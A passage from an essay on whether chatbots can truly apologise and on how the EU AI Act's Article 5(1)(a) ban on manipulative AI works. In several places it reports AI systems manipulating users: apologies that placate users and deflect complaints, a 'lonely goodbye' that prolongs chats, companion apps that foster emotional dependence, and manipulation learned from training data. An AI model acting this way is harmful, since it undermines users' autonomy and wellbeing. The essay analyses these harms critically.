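Pretending that the chatbot is sorry doesn't help much either. Magnus and colleagues accept that users might usefully pretend that chatbots make statements. People who don't believe in a giant hunter in the sky still use Orion's belt to find other stars, so they learn about the real world through the pretence. But pretending that a chatbot is sorry only adds detail to an imaginary character. Magnus and colleagues allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because users could learn something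 about its errors from its apologies.

That exception could matter a good deal to people who rely on chatbots. They would benefit from a dependable signal that a chatbot has made a mistake and won't repeat it, even if the signal isn't really an apology. Magnus and colleagues object that better behaviour after an apology doesn't prove a change of heart. The objection is hard to answer, but it matters less to someone who only wants the chatbot to stop pleading.

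A company is in a better position to apologise. It can admit what its training rewarded, accept the blame and change the training. It could even apologise through its chatbot, as the bank does through a recording, though the apology would be worth little if nothing changed. But a chatbot that readily says sorry may protect the company from complaints, because a user who feels better after an apology has less reason to contact anyone who could fix the problem. Magnus and colleagues cite a study in which people found a robot more competent and likeable after it apologised.

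### How European law avoids the question

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation without requiring anyone to decide whether chatbots have attitudes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
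2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

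The ban on manipulative AI in the European Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour. Lawmakers later added the words "or the effect", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's choices.

The European Commission interprets "purposefully" to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. This reading is close to Klenk's functional definition of manipulation. In its guidelines, the Commission says that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending them to, and it cites Carroll and his co-authors on how a system can learn manipulation from its training data. It exempts incidental manipulation, provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions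 against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, also makes some allowance for distortions that come from outside the system and that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen. These exceptions make the test resemble one for negligence. For example, the European Commission's guidelines describe a wellbeing chatbot that its makers intended to encourage healthy habits. If it exploited users' weaknesses and pushed them to exercise dangerously hard, and the makers had taken no suitable precautions, the ban would apply whatever they had intended.

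The lonely goodbye would probably be legal in all three versions. Twenty pleasant minutes on a free evening aren't a significant harm, and the effect on the user's decision may also be too small, since the Commission requires a substantial one. Yet one of the Commission's reasons for the ban is to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The staff who planned the goodbye used people in much that way, but the Act protects users from such treatment only when it is likely to harm someone.

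Months of such goodbyes might be different, because the guidelines mention companion apps that make users emotionally dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, and the recital includes harms that accumulate over time. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that this will protect people in practice, because a chatbot can worsen someone's mental health through conversations that each seem insignificant. It would also be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the decline, rather than loneliness or illness.

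The Zurich experiment might also have escaped the ban, because the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for science. The guidelines say that such research should still meet recognised ethical standards.

The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced enforcement of Article 5. The manipulation ban has kept both its thresholds in 2026, and a commentary called *EU AI Act prohibited practices* warns against mistaking it for a general ban on manipulative AI. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), says that the guidelines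 are non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Even if a company breaks the rule, the law doesn't treat the complaint as the user's in particular. She can report the company to a regulator, but so can anyone else with grounds to think it broke the rule. The regulator can fine the company but can't forgive it on her behalf. Whether she receives compensation depends on other laws.
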